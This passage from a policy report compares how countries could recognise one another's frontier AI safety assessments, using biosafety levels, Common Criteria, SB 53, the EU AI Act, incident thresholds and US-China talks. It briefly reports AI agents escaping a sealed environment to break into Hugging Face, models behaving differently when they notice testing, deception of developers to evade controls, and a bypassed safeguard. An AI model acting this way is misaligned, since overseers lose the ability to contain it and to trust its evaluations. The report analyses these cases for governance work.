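| Shared words | What terms such as "novice" or "isolated" mean | Each can read the other's reports | Little, apart from rewriting old documents |
| Shared requirements | Which models need which protection | A developer can build one set of measures for both markets | Each gives up some freedom to decide how much risk to accept |
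| Shared test methods | How to run and mark a test | Results from different testers become comparable | An outdated test may survive because changing it needs everyone's consent |
| Acceptance of findings | A pass in one country counts in the other | Nobody has to repeat the test | Each depends on assessors it doesn't control |

The last step saves the most time and carries the most risk. Suppose a developer wants to offer a model in five countries, and each takes 30 days to assess it. Assessments done one after another would take 150 days, compared with 30 under mutual recognition. But if each assessor has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability and their errors are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.03% of the time. Real assessors use similar tests and make similar mistakes, so the four extra assessments would help less than this. Mutual recognition also gives a developer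 that can choose where to apply a reason to pick the most lenient country.

The steps don't have to happen in order. A government can accept a foreign finding made under different rules if it considers those rules equivalent to its own, and laboratories can share a test while their governments disagree about what to do with the results.

### Biosafety levels across countries

Anthropic based its first levels on biosafety levels. Biologists in most countries understand the phrase "level 3 laboratory", but they don't all mean quite the same thing by it.

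The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. It defines four biosafety levels by a laboratory's working practices, safety equipment and building design. Level 1 is for microbes that don't make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for agents that can cause fatal infections through the air and have no vaccine or treatment. The manual is advisory, but regulators and funders can require laboratories to follow it.

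EU Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents, sorts the agents into four risk groups, then sets containment levels 2, 3 and 4 for the three most dangerous groups. These levels are legal minimums, so member states can set stricter rules.

The American manual recommends level 2 for most work with the hepatitis B virus. The EU puts the virus in risk group 3, which normally requires containment level 3, but marks it with two asterisks because it doesn't usually spread through the air. Member states can then let laboratories leave out some level 3 measures. Two laboratories could therefore take nearly the same precautions with the virus while one calls itself level 2 and the other level 3. A table that matched the levels by number would mislead readers, even though scientists on both sides broadly agree about how the virus spreads.

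The World Health Organization (WHO) used four numbered biosafety levels until 2020. The fourth edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* replaced them with core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures. Most laboratory work needs only the core requirements. A laboratory adds heightened measures if its risk assessment shows they are needed, and very few laboratories need maximum containment.

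The WHO was concerned that people were matching microbes' risk group numbers to laboratory levels, as if all work with a group 3 microbe needed a level 3 laboratory. The danger also depends on the procedure, since growing a virus in large volumes exposes staff to far more of it than testing an inactivated sample. The WHO dropped numbered levels almost three years before Anthropic adopted its own. Anthropic later moved in the same direction when it replaced lists of controls with arguments about risk. The WHO's approach fits each laboratory better but gives outsiders less information, because two laboratories can both have "heightened" measures and share few of them.

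No international body approves biological laboratories in general. In the EU, an employer must notify the national authority at least 30 days before it first uses biological agents from group 2, 3 or 4, and some countries also require a permit. An American laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program before holding certain agents, such as Ebola virus. But no single agency licenses every biosafety level 3 laboratory in the United States, and an institution's own biosafety committee often decides what its researchers may do. AI developers are in a similar position when their internal safety groups judge their models.

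Frontier AI needs mutual recognition more than biosafety does. Biosafety can manage without it partly because laboratories don't move. Each authority inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and a laboratory in Lyon doesn't need American approval to work there. A frontier model can serve users in a hundred countries from one data centre. Those countries' governments have good reason to care how well the developer contains the model, but most of them can't inspect the data centre.

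### What Common Criteria members accept from one another

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A company states what its product protects and which threats it addresses. A licensed laboratory, which the company pays, examines the product. A national certification body, usually a government agency, then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates within limits.

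The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, which grade how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as described. At EAL2, it also uses information about the design and the company's own tests. At EAL4, it studies the design in much more detail and examines some of the source code. EAL7 requires formal mathematical methods. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product, because a company can make narrow security claims and have a laboratory check them thoroughly.

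Under the original arrangement from 2000, members recognised certificates up to EAL4. According to Common Criteria, each member "should recognise" certificates from any member authorised to issue them. The members narrowed the arrangement in 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by the German cybersecurity agency BSI, explains that the new arrangement covers ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, plus the developer's procedures for fixing flaws. It also covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of security requirements that members and industry write together for one type of product. Article 2 of the 2014 text allows these profiles to include assurance work up to EAL4.

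Suppose a Spanish laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4, and its maker wants to sell it to the Canadian government. Under the old arrangement, Canada would have been expected to accept the whole certificate. Under the new one, it only has to accept the part up to EAL2, unless the laboratory used a collaborative profile for that type of product. Canada can still accept more or ask for further work.

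The members' reasons were mainly practical. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* called for raising the security of ordinary commercial products "without severely impacting price and timely availability". It said this required more standardisation, so that evaluation results would be comparable and reproducible. At EAL4, laboratories must use a lot of judgement about each design, and companies can make very different security claims for similar products, so two certificates at the same level may reflect quite different work. A collaborative profile specifies the threats and tests in advance. The members limited automatic acceptance to somewhat shallower evaluations, but they could be more confident that a foreign laboratory had done the same work as their own.

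Members can also refuse a certificate when they need a product to protect classified information, but only for that use. SOG-IS (2022), a group of European government agencies, has a similar exception in its 1999 recognition agreement. For smart cards and similar devices, a later version of that agreement recognises higher assurance levels than the worldwide one does. European laboratories had worked closely together on ways to attack these devices, so they had better grounds for trusting one another's results.

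The worldwide arrangement is still growing despite its narrower scope. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, meaning it accepts certificates but doesn't issue them. A similar status could suit the many countries that use frontier models but have no institute able to test them.

### Why AI is harder to certify

A firewall certificate covers one version of the product, and an evaluation often takes months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. An assessment on the usual Common Criteria timetable would have been finished long after the release and would have been little help in judging the next version. GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest and less careful than its predecessor, so a foreign government that relied on a finding about the first model would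 have been wrong about the second.

Secrecy is also a bigger obstacle than it is for commercial IT products. Common Criteria members can treat classified uses as an exception because most firewalls have nothing to do with state secrets. The security of a frontier model's weights is itself a national security matter. Before accepting a foreign finding that weights have SL4 protection, a government would want to know how the assessors tried to steal them and how close they came. Those details would help an attacker, and the government receiving them may have an intelligence service interested in the weights. An exception for national security could therefore cover most of the findings that matter for containment.

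Few organisations can test frontier models well, which makes recognition both more useful and more dangerous. A small country could rely on another country's tests instead of building its own institute. But if three organisations did all the testing for thirty countries, one organisation's error could affect all thirty. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, which suggests that even the developers' home state lacks enough capacity. There are also so few experts that independence is difficult. Since working on that report, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

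The last difference is that an AI model can respond to its containment. A virus can mutate, but it doesn't study its containment or try to mislead inspectors. The agents that broke into Hugging Face found their own way out of an environment that OpenAI had sealed. Because a sandbox that holds one model may not hold the next, a regulator couldn't apply another country's finding about isolation to a different model. A model might also behave better in one laboratory because it notices that it is being tested, but fail to notice in another, so even a careful assessor's finding may not hold elsewhere.

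These problems are a good reason to begin with something as narrow as EAL2. For example, two governments could agree on one test of biological capability, run with the safeguards off and a fixed number of attempts, and accept each other's results for a specific version of a model. Each would still decide for itself which tier the result implied. They could leave weight security and isolation until their assessors had worked together longer, as the European agencies did with smart cards.

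### Equivalence in California and the EU

SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and it violates SB 53 if it breaks that rule.

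The California clause covers only federal rules, so a report to the European Commission can't replace one to California, even if it contains the same information. The clause also doesn't cover a developer's framework, its test results or the security of its weights. California could therefore accept a federal reporting system without accepting any finding about how dangerous a model is.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act looks more like mutual recognition. It allows an assessment body in a country outside the EU to do the work of a European one if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU has had similar agreements for years with countries such as the United States and Japan, covering products such as telecommunications equipment.

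Article 39, however, covers high-risk AI systems, such as some biometric systems and AI in medical devices. These systems sometimes need a certificate from an outside body before a company can sell them. General-purpose models with systemic risk don't need this certificate, because the Commission supervises their developers directly. Even if the EU signed an agreement with the United States, an American assessor couldn't use Article 39 to certify that OpenAI had contained Astra.

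Article 92 may offer a better way to use another government's tests, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. If the Commission chose experts who had already tested the model for another government, it could avoid repeating some of their work. This would not be mutual recognition, because the Commission would still reach its own conclusion and could ignore the earlier one.

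### Joint testing and a single testing body

Government AI institutes have concentrated on the third step, shared test methods. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, false statements about supplied texts, and performance in several languages. A later exercise tested AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institutes wanted to learn how differences in their methods affected the results.

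These exercises are useful preparation for recognition because an institute that can reproduce another's result has a reason to trust it. But they were research projects, and a good result in one didn't entitle a developer to release its model anywhere. They also didn't test whether anyone could steal a model's weights. China wasn't a founding member, so the network has helped friendly governments build trust rather than helped rivals check on each other.

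Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a single body to test every developer's models. The South African news site TechCentral reports that he published the plan in July 2026 and based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private, industry-funded organisation that supervises American brokers under government oversight. AI developers would fund the new body, most of its board would be independent, and it would test for cyber, biological and deception risks.

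Under the plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. The rules would apply to frontier models from any country, whether open or closed, but would exempt start-ups and academic systems. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

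Foreign governments could use the findings of Hassabis's proposed board, but the United States wouldn't have to accept theirs. The board would include people from industry, the US government and the open-source community. TechCentral points out that African governments would have no say in decisions about which models reach their markets. Other countries would save the cost of testing but would depend on a board answerable to the US government.

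Other countries' access to frontier models already depends to some extent on the American government. In June, it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Amazon researchers had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but disabled both models worldwide and restored access two weeks later. A published test before release would make such decisions more predictable, but the American government could still use its export-control powers outside that process.

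Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, says comparable international bodies worked because countries or companies that ignored them faced real penalties. His examples are the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks. On this view, Hassabis's voluntary stage would produce suggestions rather than standards. In the mandatory stage, a developer that failed would lose access to the American market, but that penalty might not deter a Chinese developer with few American customers, which could also publish its weights.

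Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning may be a version of his idea. If so, the companies will have some influence over the shared requirements and tests, and governments will have to decide whether to accept the findings.

### Thresholds for warning other countries

Governments may find it easier to agree on when to warn one another about an incident than on when a model is safe, because a country that receives a warning doesn't have to approve anything. Both countries still have to agree on what counts as a serious incident.

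GCSP proposes a standard definition of a critical incident that would cover theft of a model's weights, a significant loss of control, the failure of biological safeguards, and autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm. Developers would have about 72 hours to report one, as in New York. The definition, unlike SB 53's, would include the theft of weights before anyone had been hurt.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The procedure works like a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

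Three kinds of incident lead to immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed: theft of weights, a developer's loss of control over its model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This idea comes from the WHO's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report every case of smallpox and certain other diseases. Waiting for proof of harm makes little sense when a developer can see that someone has copied the weights but can't see what the thief does with them.

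According to Gomez and colleagues, the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require developers to report incidents only after harm has occurred. They identify one exception in SB 53, which also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills the European gap, because signatories agree to report serious security breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days.

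Other criteria in the flowchart are whether several small incidents have the same cause, whether containing the harm requires more than one country, and whether the damage is reversible. An EU regulation on financial companies sets precise thresholds for computer failures, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, disruption lasting over 24 hours, and effects in at least two member states. Governments could set similar thresholds for AI incidents, though the numbers would need to be different.

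Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part, such as a state-sponsored cyber attack, but less well for psychological harm that builds up over many conversations. A case of strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent led only to an alert, and an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, led to no response. Governments that worry most about loss of control or terrorism might want lower thresholds for these risks.

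The test was small, and the researchers chose the incidents themselves, so it can't show how often the criteria would miss a serious case. But it does give governments specific results to debate. For example, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have led to immediate escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. A government that thought this excessive could say which criterion it would change.

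### Recognition among allies and verification between rivals

If the British institute tells its American counterpart that a model has failed a test, the Americans mainly need to know whether the British tested it competently. If China's government told them the same thing, they would also have to consider whether it was telling the truth. Rivals therefore can't rely on recognition as allies can. They need verification, meaning evidence that each side can check for itself or that both trust a third party to check.

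Smallpox provides a biosafety precedent for verifying containment internationally. The only official stocks of the virus are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO teams inspect both about every two years, so neither country has to rely on the other's assurances about how well its laboratory contains the virus. But inspecting known stocks can't prove that nobody has a hidden sample. Model weights would be even harder to account for because they can be copied in minutes and fit on ordinary storage drives.

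The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but haven't reached the verification stage. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) describes a September 2026 meeting as their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at the White House to set up a safety channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue was due to meet by November.

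It is uncertain whether the United States and China have agreed even on terminology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two days later, China's foreign ministry was still referring to a dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the ministry also wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for global AI governance. China therefore hasn't accepted that a bilateral arrangement with Washington should set global rules.

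On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices in their dialogue for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Exchanging practices could eventually lead to shared test methods, but neither side has offered to accept the other's test results.

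On the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had held technical-level conversations and had nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). No separate session of the formal dialogue appears to have taken place by early December.

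After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he didn't explain what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

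The agreement between Trump and Xi would be hard to verify. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would first have to define a "major" military action and decide how much a human must do. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, but perhaps not in the way the two leaders intended. An outside observer of the attack couldn't tell how long the officer had taken to decide.

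The incident channel is more promising because some warnings can be checked. If China warned that an escaped model was attacking American hospitals, the hospitals could look for the attack. A warning about stolen weights would be more awkward, because the country that had lost them would have to decide whether to reveal what it knew about the theft to a government that might be the main suspect.

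Arms control agreements often rely on counting physical objects, such as missiles, and the closest equivalent for AI would be counting chips or data centres. China would have to disclose its computing power while the United States is trying to limit that power. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that argument gives China little reason to reveal how far behind it is.

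Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A written definition of a serious incident would be a modest result, but without that definition, each government will have to guess which incidents the other expects to hear about.
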